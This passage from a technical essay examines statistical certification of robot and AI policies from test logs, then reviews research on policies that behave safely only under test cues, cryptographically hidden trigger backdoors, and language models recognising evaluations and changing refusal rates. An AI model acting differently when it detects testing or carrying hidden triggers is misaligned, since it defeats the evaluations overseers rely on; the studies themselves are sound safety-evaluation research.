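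*Confidence Sequences* compares 20 combinations of methods for finding the best achievable probability of reaching a goal in standard benchmark models. Each combination is scored by how many samples it needed relative to the best one on each model, averaged over the models. The best score was 1.3, and an earlier sound algorithm scored 50. Clopper–Pearson bounds with α halved at each checkpoint scored 1.6 when the program updated its results after every sample and used them to direct further sampling, but 19 in the older loop, which has separate sampling and solving phases. Much of the improvement therefore comes from directing the samples, which a tester who certifies a fixed policy from recorded runs has little opportunity to do.

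For existing logs, Baheri and Wei recommend a confidence sequence or data reserved for certification. Anyone who has seen the visit counts can no longer fix n in advance.

### What a tester may choose after seeing the data

If the data includes actions, the confidence level of a certificate built from rows does not depend on the policy or the goal. The tester can therefore choose both after studying the data, as long as the states stay the same. This is also why Baheri and Wei can use the same logs to design a shield and to certify it.

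Whole-run counts don't allow this freedom. Suppose an engineer trains 20 policies that all fail in exactly 1% of runs, and tests each one 299 times. The chance that at least one never fails in testing is 64%. If the engineer reports only that policy, the test doesn't support the claim that its failure rate is "below 1% at 95% confidence". Dividing α among the 20 policies corrects this and raises the requirement from 299 clean runs to 597.

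With counts of moves from state to state that don't record actions, the tester can still choose the goal and time limit afterwards, but only for the policy that produced the data. Retraining, like the vendor's update to the braking, changes the rows, so the new policy needs new runs.

Redesigning the states is riskier, since it can look like an improvement to the model. Suppose the robot collides on 0.6% of its corridor visits whatever the conditions, and the tester has logged 20 irrelevant features of each visit, such as whether a nearby light was on. Each feature splits 1,000 visits into two halves of 500. There is a roughly even chance that at least one of these halves contains no collisions. If the tester makes that half a new state, the upper bound on its collision rate is 0.00597, which is below the true rate of 0.006. The probability of such an error is nominally only 5%.

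Baheri and Wei say their result doesn't cover states revised in this way, and advise keeping development logs separate from certification logs. The tester should divide the logs by whole runs, so that anything peculiar to one run can't influence both the design and the test. If the possible refinements are few and the tester lists them beforehand, dividing α among them also works. The example would then need 40 bounds, one for each half of each feature, and the bound for a clean half would rise from 0.0060 to 0.0133.

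## What if the model's states leave out something that matters?

A tester who fixes the states before collecting data can still choose them badly. A label such as "corridor" groups positions that carry different risks. It also leaves out conditions that last from one stage to the next, such as a bent wheel or low sun shining into the camera. In either case, the certificate can be wrong even if the counts are accurate and the robot works under exactly the conditions of the test.

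### One cell, many positions

For a continuous system, an abstraction usually divides the real states into cells and makes each cell one state of the IMDP. Suppose a cell covers one stretch of the corridor, and the chance of a collision at the next step is 0.001 in the middle but 0.010 beside the wall. If the robot is beside the wall on 10% of its visits, the observed collision frequency tends towards

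0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.010 = 0.0019.

As visits accumulate, the Clopper–Pearson interval narrows around 0.0019, the average probability over the robot's positions in the test. It eventually excludes 0.010, the probability for a robot beside the wall. The average depends on how often the robot was in each position, so a new policy that stays beside the wall would raise it to 0.010 even if the corridor stayed the same.

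A sound interval has to cover the whole cell. Write ψ(x, s′) for the probability that the next state lies in cell s′ when the real state is x. The bounds for cell s must satisfy

ℓ(s, s′) ≤ ψ(x, s′) ≤ u(s, s′) for every x in s.

With such intervals, the earlier proof by induction works for real states instead of cells. Let Wₖ(x) be the true probability of success from x within k steps, and suppose it is never below the worst-case value Vₖ of the cell that contains x. Then, for x in cell s,

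Wₖ₊₁(x) ≥ Σ ψ(x, s′) · Vₖ(s′) ≥ Vₖ₊₁(s),

because ψ(x, ·) is one of the rows the adversary may choose. The adversary now picks the position within the cell as well as the statistical error. The cells need not have the Markov property, but the real states must.

Cells on a boundary need similar caution. A cell may count as part of the goal only if all of it lies in the goal, and must count as unsafe if any of it is unsafe. (Nazeri and colleagues describe this rule in words, but their printed formula admits a cell to the goal if any part of it qualifies, which must be a slip.)

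### Covering a cell with samples

Nobody can sample every point of a cell, so sound intervals require some knowledge of how behaviour changes between points. Nazeri and colleagues assume that the system has the form

xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ) + wₖ,

where u is a control input, such as a torque, and w is random noise. The noise is additive, so a gust displaces the robot by the same amount wherever it is. Its distribution is unknown, but the noise values at different steps are i.i.d., and the tester can sample them separately. The function f may also be unknown, provided the tester can run it without noise and knows a Lipschitz constant for it. This is a number L such that two states a distance d apart are at most L·d apart one step later under the same input.

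Each action in their IMDP steers the system so that, without noise, the next state would land in a given target box, which is a scaled copy of one of the cells. An action is available in a cell only if some input achieves this from every point in the cell. The researchers check this by simulating f on a grid of points and inputs, and they use the Lipschitz constant to cover the points in between.

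After that, only the noise matters. The method shifts the whole target box by each recorded noise value. The value counts towards both the lower and upper bounds for cell s′ if the shifted box lies entirely inside s′, and only towards the upper bound if the box partly overlaps s′. Both counts are binomial, so each gets a Clopper–Pearson bound.

In a one-dimensional example, the cell is one metre long and the target box runs from 0.3 to 0.7 metres. Gusts shift the robot by up to half a metre in either direction, with all shifts equally likely. A robot aimed at 0.5 metres always ends up in the cell, while one aimed at 0.3 metres does so with probability 0.8, so the narrowest sound interval is 0.8 to 1. The counting rule gives a wider interval because the whole box stays in the cell only if the shift is at most 0.3 metres, which has probability 0.6. More noise samples bring the counting rule's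 interval closer to 0.6 to 1, but narrowing it beyond that requires a smaller target box.

The theorem that connects the IMDP to the real system states that, for every policy σ in the IMDP, there is a policy π for the real system with

min over the adversary's choices of Pr(σ succeeds in the IMDP) ≤ Pr(π succeeds in the real system).

With estimated intervals, the inequality holds with probability at least 1 − α if the engineer divides α among the transitions.

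### What the scenario approach cost

In their earlier work, Badings and colleagues obtained their intervals from the scenario approach, a theory from optimization. It bounds the probability that a new sample will violate constraints chosen to fit earlier samples. With N noise samples and an error allowance of δ for an interval, this gives the Clopper–Pearson equations with δ/(2N) in place of δ/2. The allowance is therefore N times smaller than necessary, which explains why Meggendorfer and colleagues found the intervals wider. If none of 1,000 samples lands in a region and δ is 0.01, the scenario approach gives an upper bound of 0.0121 on the probability of landing there, against 0.0053 for Clopper–Pearson.

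Nazeri and colleagues compared the two on three simulated systems with two state variables each. These are the certified probabilities of reaching the goal safely from a fixed starting state, with no time limit and at 95% confidence:

| System | Scenario, 1,000 samples | Clopper–Pearson, 1,000 | Scenario, 10,000 | Clopper–Pearson, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.203 | 0.343 | 0.732 | 0.761 |
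| Oscillator | 0.149 | 0.225 | 0.437 | 0.471 |
| Car parking | 0.001 | 0.016 | 0.490 | 0.572 |

Clopper–Pearson does better in every case, but taking ten times as many samples helps far more. The unnecessary factor N has a limited effect because it enters through a logarithm, and each model already divides α among more than 100,000 transitions. The size of the target boxes had a larger effect. Limiting each box to the size of its cell left fewer actions available. The bounds for the pendulum and the oscillator then fell to 0, and the bound for the car fell to 0.224, even with 10,000 samples and Clopper–Pearson intervals.

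Nazeri and colleagues note that the method suits only systems with few state variables. The car model divides each of its two variables into 40 parts, which makes 1,600 cells. Six variables at the same resolution would make about four billion.

Badings and colleagues avoided the spread within a cell. Their controller steers every state in a cell to the same target point, so only the noise determines where the system ends up. All states in the cell then share one row, and ordinary counts are sound. This requires known linear dynamics and actuators strong enough to reach the target point from anywhere in the cell. With a simulated drone in strong turbulence, the guarantees held in 10,000 simulated flights per controller. Guarantees computed from plain frequencies, without intervals, far exceeded what the drone achieved.

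*Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics* uses data closer to what ordinary logs contain. It needs only records of a state, an input and the next state, with the noise already mixed in, plus a bound on the Lipschitz constant. It centres a box on each recorded next state, large enough to cover wherever any other state in the cell could have landed under the same noise.

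These boxes grow quickly. With a Lipschitz constant of 1, a record from the centre of a cell needs a margin of half a cell width on each side, and a record from the edge needs a full width. The box is at least as wide as a cell, so it practically never fits inside one, and the lower bounds are zero. In the paper's test with a car in a small maze, the certificates were uninformative until the researchers split each cell into smaller pieces. The test used 200 million records for 144 cells.

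### When the policy is already trained

Each of the three methods constructs a policy, and its guarantee applies to that policy. In Nazeri and colleagues' method, the policy steers into the target boxes. A network trained by someone else wasn't built to steer into those boxes, so the theorem gives no bound on its success probability.

To certify the network, the tester has to bound the behaviour of the system and the network together over each cell. If the next state changes by at most L_X per unit of state and L_U per unit of input, and the network's output changes by at most L_π per unit of state, then L_X + L_U · L_π is a Lipschitz constant for the combination. But L_π may be very large, and a network that switches abruptly from accelerating to braking has no finite L_π.

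Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, directly analyze networks that choose actions at random, with probabilities that depend on the state. For each cell, they compute lower and upper bounds on the probability of each action anywhere in the cell by expressing the network as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. These bounds become the intervals of an IMDP, in which the adversary also chooses which part of the cell the system is in. They prove that the highest probability of failure within a given number of steps in this IMDP is at least the true probability.

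In the braking example, the average collision probability at the blind corner was 0.002. If the network brakes with a probability between 0.5 and 1 depending on the exact position, the collision probability ranges from 0.006 where it brakes with probability 0.5 to 0.001 where it always brakes. A sound interval from such an analysis has to include both values.

Bacci and Parker's intervals have no statistical error, but their method needs the network's weights and a known model of the environment, which they assume is deterministic. Simple versions of the method produced intervals too wide to be useful, so they split cells repeatedly, using samples to decide where. A tester who can't see the policy's weights and has no model of the building can't use this method. That tester has only averages over the positions that occurred in the test, and whether these are enough depends on how the tester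 collected them.

### Glare that lasts for a whole run

Suppose the robot crashes if its camera misjudges its position three times in a row. The model's states record the number of consecutive errors (none, one or two) and whether the robot has crashed. Low sun causes glare on 10% of runs. Glare lasts the whole run and causes an error at every step, and the camera makes no errors without it. In a run of three steps, the robot therefore crashes exactly when there is glare, so the crash probability is 0.1.

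A tester with a simulator might sample each state separately. For every draw, the simulator puts the robot in the chosen state, picks new lighting and runs one step. The next error then has probability 0.1 in each of the three states, and the model gives a crash probability of

0.1³ = 0.001,

a hundredth of the true value. With 1,000 draws from each state, 100 errors in each set and α = 0.05 divided among three upper bounds, the tester would certify a crash probability of at most 0.0018. Further draws would only bring the bound closer to 0.001.

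Each interval contains the true probability for the draws behind it, but those draws differ from a real run because each one replaced the lighting. In a real run, a robot that has made one error must be in glare, so it is certain to make another. The certificate's proof requires that what happens after the next step depends only on the next state, but here it also depends on the lighting. The states already record the recent errors, so a longer memory of errors would not help. If the tester can measure glare, they can add it to the state and have each reset restore it.

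Counts from whole runs give a different result. If 100 of 1,000 runs have glare, the tester sees 100 errors at the first step. In all 100 of those runs, the robot then makes a second error and a third. The product of the frequencies is 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1, which is the correct probability of three errors in a row.

For this to work, the tester must count each step separately. The 900 runs without glare return to the state "no errors" after the first and second steps, which adds 1,800 visits. Pooling all 2,800 visits would give an error frequency of 0.036, and the model would also predict a crash probability of 0.036.

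With separate rows for each step, the result is correct because

Pr(sₖ₊₁ = s′) = Σ Pr(sₖ = s) · Pr(sₖ₊₁ = s′ | sₖ = s)

holds for any random process, whether or not it has the Markov property. If runs stay where they are once they reach the goal or become unsafe, applying the formula h times gives the true reach-avoid probability. Each run also visits a given state at a given step at most once, so the outcomes from different runs are independent. Clopper–Pearson bounds on these rows, followed by robust value iteration, therefore give a valid certificate whatever the states leave out. The same holds for positions within a cell, since the counts average over the positions that occur at each step.

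The delivery robot passes each stage at a fixed step, so its certificate of 0.9878 remains valid even with the bent wheel. But the certificate covers only the tested policy, started as in the test. The tester can no longer reuse the rows for a new policy, start the analysis in the corridor, assume the dispatcher's worst decision or test the emergency brake separately. Nearly everything the IMDP offers over counting successful runs therefore depends on the Markov property.

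### Paying for a limited amount of memory

Real systems rarely have the Markov property exactly. Baheri and Wei prove that a small violation has a limited cost. Take all histories that end in the same state and compare the probabilities of the next state after a given action. Suppose that any two of these rows differ by at most η in L1 distance. The tester then adds η to the radius of each L1 ball and repeats the robust value iteration. Over T steps, the upper bound on the probability of an unsafe outcome rises by at most

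T · η / 2.

By their martingale argument, with probability at least 1 − α, the average row over the counted visits lies within the original radius of the observed frequencies, even if the probabilities differ between visits. Each history's row is within η of that average, so the wider ball contains it. The induction then runs over histories instead of states. Changing a row by η in L1 distance moves only η/2 of probability, so the risk rises by at most η/2 per step.

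With T = 100 and η = 0.002, the added risk is 0.1. A certificate that allowed a 5% risk would allow 15%, even though a hidden condition could change any next-step probability by at most 0.001. The actual increase in risk can be nearly this large. If a worn tyre raises the collision probability from 0 to 0.001 at every step, a robot with that tyre collides within 100 steps with probability 0.095. The bound has to cover this robot even if worn tyres are rare, because it holds for each history and not just for the average run.

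The result can't help with the glare example. If the history includes the lighting, an error is certain in some histories and impossible in others, so η has its largest possible value, 2, and the wider balls allow any outcome.

A small η is also hard to establish. To keep the added risk below 0.01 over 100 steps, η must be below 0.0002. Showing that a collision probability is below 0.0001 both with and without some condition takes about 30,000 visits for each case at 95% confidence, even if no collisions occur, and the tester has to know which condition to look for. Baheri and Wei therefore treat η as a tolerance that the engineer declares, much like a bound on unmodelled dynamics in control engineering.

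### Testing for the Markov property

Logs of whole runs can reveal some violations of the Markov property. Baheri and Wei test whether the next state still depends on the previous one once the current state and action are known. For each state-action pair with enough data, they group the visits by previous state and use a likelihood-ratio test to compare the successors between groups. They correct for the number of tests so that, on average, at most 5% of the pairs they flag are false alarms. They also report the largest L1 distance between groups and compare it with the 95% quantile of this distance when the group labels are shuffled.

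They ran the test on their simulated grid, which has the Markov property by design, and on a simulated file system in which a software agent must obtain confirmation before changing protected files. Then they deliberately removed the record of this confirmation from the file system's states:

| Model | Visits grouped by | Rows tested | Rows flagged | Largest distance | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
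| Grid | previous state | 160 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| File system | previous state | 15 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| File system, confirmation removed | previous state | 7 | 4 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| File system, confirmation removed | previous state and action | 7 | 2 | 0.63 | 0.37 |

The test detected the missing confirmation. However, grouping by more of the history leaves less data in each group. When Baheri and Wei also grouped by the previous action, they flagged two of the seven rows instead of four, and no row on the grid had enough data left to test.

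If the test finds no problem, that is only weak evidence that the states are adequate, because random variation alone produces distances far larger than a certificate can tolerate. On the grid, where runs last 16 steps, a true η of 0.14 would add more than 1 to the risk bound and make it meaningless. On the file system, where runs last 10 steps, a true η of 0.08 would add 0.4, when the whole risk budget is 0.05. Baheri and Wei state that their theorem needs the largest difference over all histories, which the test does not measure, and that the test can refute a choice of states but never certify one.

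The test also misses any dependence that doesn't show up in the previous state. For example, the delivery robot always enters the corridor from the yard, so there is only one group and nothing to compare it with, even if a wheel is bent. Data from separate resets have no previous state. The tester who drew new lighting for every step would find nothing wrong, however many draws they made.

Thirty whole runs would probably expose that tester's mistake. If the true crash probability is 0.1, the chance of at least one crash in 30 runs is 96%, and a crash would be very unlikely if the certified bound of 0.0018 were right. Smaller errors take more runs to find. To confirm the bound of 0.0018 at 95% confidence, the tester would need about 1,700 whole runs without a crash, which would be enough to certify the robot without the model.

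## What does the certificate say when deployment differs from sampling?

Whole runs can expose badly chosen states, but only under the conditions of the test. A hidden condition such as glare doesn't distort a count of whole runs if it is as common in use as it was in the test. If it becomes more common, the count no longer describes the robot's failure rate, and the rows may not describe its behaviour either.

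### One sum, two sets of weights

Let w(c) be the share of test runs that take place in context c, v(c) the share of deployment runs in that context, and f(c) the probability that a run in context c fails. The two failure rates are

in the test: q = Σ w(c) · f(c),
in deployment: q′ = Σ v(c) · f(c).

The certificate bounds q. Its proof never uses the weights v(c), so it does not bound q′ unless the two sets of weights are equal.

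Suppose the robot always crashes on a freshly polished floor because the polish disrupts its distance sensor. Only 0.1% of test runs take place just after polishing, so the probability that 1,000 runs include none of these is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.37. In that case the tester sees no failures and certifies, at 95% confidence, that at most 0.30% of runs fail. This certificate is correct, because the true failure rate under test conditions is 0.1%. But if a customer polishes the floors so often that 20% of deliveries take place just after polishing, at least 20% of deliveries fail.

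The certificate does imply something about single contexts. No term of the sum can exceed the total, so

f(c) ≤ q / w(c).

If q is at most 0.003, a context that made up 10% of the test has a failure probability of at most 0.03. For a context that made up less than 0.3% of the test, the inequality allows any failure probability up to 1. With 10,000 runs without a failure, this threshold falls to 0.03%. For a context with w(c) = 0, the inequality gives no limit, however many runs are sampled.

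### Four ways for conditions to change

In deployment, the robot may visit different states, its surroundings may respond differently in the same state, the policy may act differently, or people may adapt to it. A change in which states the robot visits invalidates certificates built from whole runs, but not those built from rows.

Suppose the robot enters the building either by the main entrance, where it collides with probability 0.001, or by a ramp, where it collides with probability 0.02, and never collides anywhere else. In 10,000 test runs, it collides in 10 of the 9,900 that use the entrance and 2 of the 100 that use the ramp. Counting failures over whole runs gives an upper bound of 0.0019 on the failure rate. If half the deliveries in deployment use the ramp, the true failure rate is 0.0105, more than five times the bound.

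A tester who treats the entrance and the ramp as separate states, and divides α = 0.05 between them, gets upper bounds of 0.0019 and 0.070. For an even mix, the combined bound is 0.036, which is above the true rate, and the operator can recompute it for any other mix. The induction behind robust value iteration proves a bound for each state separately, so each bound holds however often the runs visit that state. If the test had never used the ramp, the ramp's upper bound would be 1, which is valid but useless.

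This protection requires the Markov property and states detailed enough to predict what happens next. If the robot drives closer to the wall than it did during sampling, the corridor's transition probabilities change even though the robot is still in the corridor. Estimating separate transition probabilities for each time step dealt with glare, but those estimates hold only for the mix of runs that was tested.

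A customer who polishes the floors more often changes how the surroundings respond. The robot passes through the same yard, corridor and lobby, but it collides more often in the lobby. The old intervals may be narrow and correct for the old floor, and the new row can still lie outside them. Both kinds of certificate then fail. (If the tester had made "polished lobby" a separate state, the same change would only have affected which states the robot visits.)

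The policy can also change without an update from the vendor. Suppose the safety crew wears reflective vests during every test run, and the robot brakes less often at the blind corner when it sees no vest. Collisions in the corridor then become more frequent in deployment, as they did after the vendor's update, but the test counts of whole runs and of moves between states don't reflect the increase. If the tester recorded actions, the rows for braking and not braking remain correct, but the braking frequency used in the certificate is wrong. Only the version of the certificate that assumes the worst action in every state still holds.

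People who react to the robot make the weights v(c) depend on the policy. Office workers may learn that it always gives way and start to cut across its path. A thief may discover that a sheet of foil on the floor has the same effect as fresh polish. Against an opponent who can choose the context of every run, the deployment failure rate is no longer an average. It becomes

max over c of f(c),

which is 1 in the example of the polished floor. The adversary in the IMDP offers no protection here, because it can only choose probabilities within intervals that the tester estimated before the thief appeared. Failures are no longer independent either, since the thief will repeat whatever worked.

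### A thousand runs at ten sites

A context often lasts much longer than one run. If a tester makes 100 clean runs at each of 10 sites, the record has 1,000 runs but only 10 samples of sites. Suppose the sites are a random sample of those where the robot will work. With 95% confidence, the probability that a new site would show at least one failure in 100 runs is at most

1 − 0.05^(1/10) = 0.26.

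The same figure bounds the failure probability of a single run at a new site, since one run can't be more likely to fail than 100 runs are to include a failure. The bound would still hold if the robot failed every run at a quarter of all sites.

Treating the runs as 1,000 independent samples gives 0.0030 instead, and this can be badly wrong. Suppose one site in ten has a glass door that the robot hits on half of its runs, so the average failure rate over all sites is 5%. Ten random sites include no such door with probability 0.9¹⁰ = 0.35, so about a third of tests would end with a certificate of 0.3%.

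More runs at the same ten sites don't lower the bound for a new site, which would stay at 0.26 even after 10,000 clean runs at each. But one clean run at each of a thousand sites would justify a bound of 0.0030 for a run at a new site.

For the ten tested sites themselves, 0.0030 is a valid bound on the average failure rate, provided the robot will use them equally. If their failure probabilities are f₁ to f₁₀ with average f̄, the chance of a clean record is

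( (1 − f₁) · … · (1 − f₁₀) )¹⁰⁰ ≤ (1 − f̄)¹⁰⁰⁰,

because a product of numbers with a fixed average is largest when they are all equal. A chain of ten warehouses that tests the robot in every one can therefore use the figure, but a vendor with an eleventh customer can't.

Responses in language model tests also come in groups. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026) collected 47,880 responses by giving four models 399 prompts, each in six languages and with five different introductory notes. They warn that treating responses to the same prompt as independent would understate the standard errors. The 199 harmful prompts account for 23,880 of the responses. If all of these had been refusals, treating them as independent would give a bound of 0.00013 on the failure rate. Counting prompts instead gives a bound of 0.015 on the probability that a new prompt would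 draw a failure in at least one of its 120 variants.

### Policies that no test can separate

A context that never occurs in the test raises a different problem from one that the test happened to miss. Take two policies, π and π′, that act alike in every context with w(c) > 0. The probability of recording a particular trajectory τ under π is

Pr(τ) = Σ w(c) · Pr(s₀ | c) · Π π(aₖ | history, c) · Pr(sₖ₊₁ | history, aₖ, c),

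with the product running over the steps. Replacing π with π′ changes no term whose weight is above zero, so every trajectory is equally likely under both. The same is true of every data set, however large, and of any certificate computed from it. A test that accepts a safe π with probability 0.95 also accepts π′ with probability 0.95, even if π′ always crashes in the contexts that the test left out.

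*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves this for agents that can observe a signal correlated with being tested. The theorem assumes that the test covers a finite set of histories, that policies may depend on the signal, and that there are two policies that agree throughout the test but differ elsewhere. The conclusion follows almost directly from the last assumption, so the theorem matters in practice only if such pairs exist among the policies people actually train. The theorem is also about identifying the policy, which is a more ambitious goal than certification. A certificate only needs to bound the policy's failure rate, and the bound for test conditions is correct for both policies.

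Santos-Grueiro illustrates the theorem with a simulated agent that crosses a grid with deadly lava tiles. In the test, guardrails always surround the bridge. In deployment they are present only half the time, though the lava is the same. One policy always avoids the lava. The other takes a short cut whenever it sees few guardrails. These are the failure rates over 100,000 episodes each:

| Policy | Test | Deployment |
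|---|---|---|
| Always careful | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Careful near guardrails | 0.008% | 48.381% |

From the second policy's 8 test failures, a tester could certify a failure rate of at most 0.0144% at 95% confidence. Its failure rate in deployment is more than 3,000 times higher. The formula for q′ implies that this policy fails in about 97% of episodes without guardrails. Both policies were designed to illustrate the gap between certified and deployment failure rates, so they show how large it can be but not how often it occurs.

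A policy can act differently in deployment only if something it observes is different there. Santos-Grueiro derives a limit from this. Let R be a fair coin toss between test and deployment, and Z what the policy observes. The probability of any given behaviour then differs between the two settings by at most

√( 2 · I(Z; R) ),

where I is the mutual information, which measures how much Z reveals about R (in nats, the unit based on natural logarithms). A cue that is present in 57% of test runs and 43% of deployment runs carries about 0.01 nats, which allows a difference of 14 percentage points. A policy that fails whenever the cue is absent reaches this limit, but it also fails in 43% of test runs, so the tester would notice. For a failure to stay hidden, the cue has to be present in almost every test run, as the guardrails were.

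To show that a language model can implement such a policy, Santos-Grueiro trained Llama-3.2-3B to output the label REFUSE after an introduction announcing an evaluation and COMPLY after one announcing deployment. With the exact introductions used in training, the model chose the right label for every new prompt. With reworded introductions, only 459 of 2,880 outputs were right, and about two thirds contained neither label. After the reworded deployment introductions, it produced REFUSE 501 times and COMPLY once. The switch evidently responded to particular wording rather than to being tested, and a response to wording is enough for the theorem to apply.

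### How much error is unavoidable?

If the dangerous context is merely rare in the test, enough runs will eventually reveal it. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates the error that remains before then. A safe and an unsafe model give the same outputs except on "trigger" inputs, which make up at most a share ε of test inputs and at least a share δ of deployment inputs. On these, the unsafe model's average loss, on a scale from 0 to 1, is higher by L. A tester draws m independent test inputs and estimates the average loss in deployment. Whatever method the tester uses, the expected error for at least one of the two models is at least

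(δL/4) · (1 − ε)ᵐ.

The two deployment losses differ by at least δL. With probability at least (1 − ε)ᵐ, none of the inputs is a trigger, so the outputs contain no information about which model produced them. In that case, any estimate must be wrong by at least δL/2 on average over the two models, and a guess halfway between the two losses achieves this. This argument gives a lower bound of (δL/2) · (1 − ε)ᵐ, twice Srivastava's bound.

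For the polished floor, ε is 0.001, δ is 0.2 and L is 1. After 1,000 runs, the unavoidable error is 0.018 by Srivastava's formula and 0.037 by the sharper one. Srivastava calculates that, at this ε, 2,996 inputs have a 95% chance of including at least one trigger.

The requirement that the two models behave identically outside the trigger is hard to meet in a real test. A robot that crashes on fresh polish may well wobble on a slightly glossy floor, and such near misses would warn the tester. Another assumption, that a single trigger input always exposes the unsafe model, makes the tester's job easier. If fresh polish caused a crash on only one run in ten, 1,000 runs would show no crash with probability 0.90 instead of 0.37. Srivastava extends the results to triggers that reveal only part of the difference, but the extension for testers who choose their inputs contains a mistake. It multiplies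 the bound by 1 − c, where c is 1 for triggers that reveal everything, so the bound for those triggers is 0, although the paper claims that it matches the positive bound of the main theorem.

The bound also depends on the tester knowing nothing about deployment and sampling passively. In Srivastava's example, a self-driving car is tested where snow is rare, but its owner lives in a snowy region. An engineer who thinks of snow can test the car somewhere cold, and the passive bound then no longer applies.

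A second theorem covers testers who choose their inputs, but its triggers are unlike snow. A randomly drawn function scatters them over all possible inputs, so every choice has the same chance ε of hitting one. The lower bound on the error is then

(εL/4) · (1 − mε).

The bound contains ε instead of δ because deployment inputs also hit these scattered triggers at an average rate of only ε. When ε = 0.001, the bound is at most 0.00025, so it doesn't show that choosing inputs carefully fails when conditions change a lot.

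Srivastava uses cryptography to obtain a large change. The model checks whether one part of its input is a secret function of another part. Whoever controls deployment holds a key that makes such inputs easy to construct, so every deployment input can be a trigger, while a tester without the key has practically no chance of finding one. This result relies on standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions, and it fails if the tester can compute the secret function. It describes deliberate sabotage, which is a concern when a buyer doesn't trust the vendor, but it has little bearing on changes in floors or weather. Srivastava also states that the bounds concern worst-case models and do not imply that ordinary trained models have hidden triggers, which is an empirical question.

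### Can language models recognise a test?

Signs of testing are an extreme kind of context, because they can appear in every test run and in no deployment run. Researchers call a language model's ability to recognise them evaluation awareness. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* treats it as a threat to external validity, the extent to which a finding holds outside the study that produced it. Evaluation awareness invalidates a certificate only if the model also acts differently when it recognises a test.

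In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave 500 chat transcripts to 37 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) and asked which transcripts came from tests and which from real use. The models had 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The best model, Qwen3-14B, reached 0.714, compared with 0.819 for human annotators in earlier work, and 24 of the 37 did significantly better than chance. Training a model to follow instructions raised its score by 0.05 to 0.17, while a tenfold increase in size added about 0.07.

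Much of this ability turned out to be format recognition. Test questions tend to look like exam questions, so Nayan and colleagues also used 5,733 prompts in which test and non-test prompts each came in both benchmark-style and casual wording. The best score fell to 0.622. An instruction-trained 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model dropped from 0.676 to 0.508, which is close to guessing.

A model might still represent the difference internally without expressing it in its answers. Researchers test for this with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* reports that probes in Llama-3.3-70B separate test prompts from deployment prompts and also classify current safety evaluations as tests. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language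 Models*, find that this internal signal grows with model size as a power law across 15 models. Nayan and colleagues found a weaker dependence on size in the models' answers, but the two measures are different.

Probes can also detect a prompt's format rather than its purpose. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* finds that they respond overwhelmingly to the structured format of benchmarks and fail to generalise to free-form prompts. Nayan and colleagues report AUROCs between 0.63 and 0.75 for probes in ten Gemma models, on prompts that separate format from purpose. These figures are inflated because they come from the best of 25 to 47 layers in each model. The averages over all layers lie between 0.46 and 0.60.

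Asking the model is no more reliable. Its answer to "is this a test?" does not show whether it recognised the test while working on the original task, as *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can search that reasoning for remarks about being tested. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes recognition that the model states in its reasoning from recognition that appears only in its activations.

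Many models rarely voice evaluation awareness. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), voiced recognition stayed below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models. The post *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports second-hand that two outside evaluators, Apollo and METR, found evaluation awareness in their reviews of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and that the later model Mythos behaved as if it recognised tests without any trace of this in its reasoning.

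### Do they act differently?

To measure behaviour, Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models harmful requests in their original wording and in four other framings. A separate language model judged whether each response complied. Averaged over the models, these were the rates of compliance:

| Framing | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Original wording | 18.0% |
| "This is a real situation" | 12.2% |
| "A grader will assess your response" | 13.2% |
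| Each of the other two framings | 18.1% |

Of the 140 comparisons with the original wording, 21 were statistically significant. Some effects were large. One model's compliance fell by 44.3 percentage points, and Qwen2-7B's rose by 30.1 points when the request described a hypothetical situation. Noise in the procedure can't explain such changes, since repeated, identical harmless prompts gave rates that differed by only 0.14 points on average. But the results depended heavily on the judge, and only one comparison remained significant when a keyword search replaced the language model.

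The experiment shows that a sentence or two of context can shift the failure rate of some models by tens of percentage points, and a certificate has to assume that no such shift occurs. Nayan and colleagues conclude that benchmark scores overstate how safely a model behaves in use, but the averages in this experiment don't support that. Mentioning a grader reduced compliance by one point less than mentioning a real situation did, whereas it should have reduced compliance more if models behaved more safely during tests.

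In a second experiment, a small version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 received 2,587 pairs of prompts, each presenting the same task once as real and once as hypothetical. Outright refusals fell from 16.5% in the real version to 10.7% in the hypothetical one. Compliance barely changed, from 11.2% to 11.4%, because most of the lost refusals became ambiguous answers. Whether the model was less safe in the hypothetical version depends on whether an ambiguous answer counts as a failure.

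Garg and colleagues found a more consistent effect with four larger models. They compared an introduction without any note about monitoring with others that added one. These are the average changes in the rate of refusal, in percentage points:

| Note | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Responses are logged to improve the service | +2.5 | +0.4 |
| Responses are logged and a safety team reviews them | +7.1 | +1.8 |
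| This is a formal safety evaluation | +13.8 | +3.9 |

The explicit note raised refusal of harmful requests in all 24 combinations of model and language, and the increase was significant in 23. The plain logging note had no significant effect in two of the four models. Mentioning a safety team added 4.6 points to the effect of logging alone (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 5.7), so the models were not just reacting to being observed.

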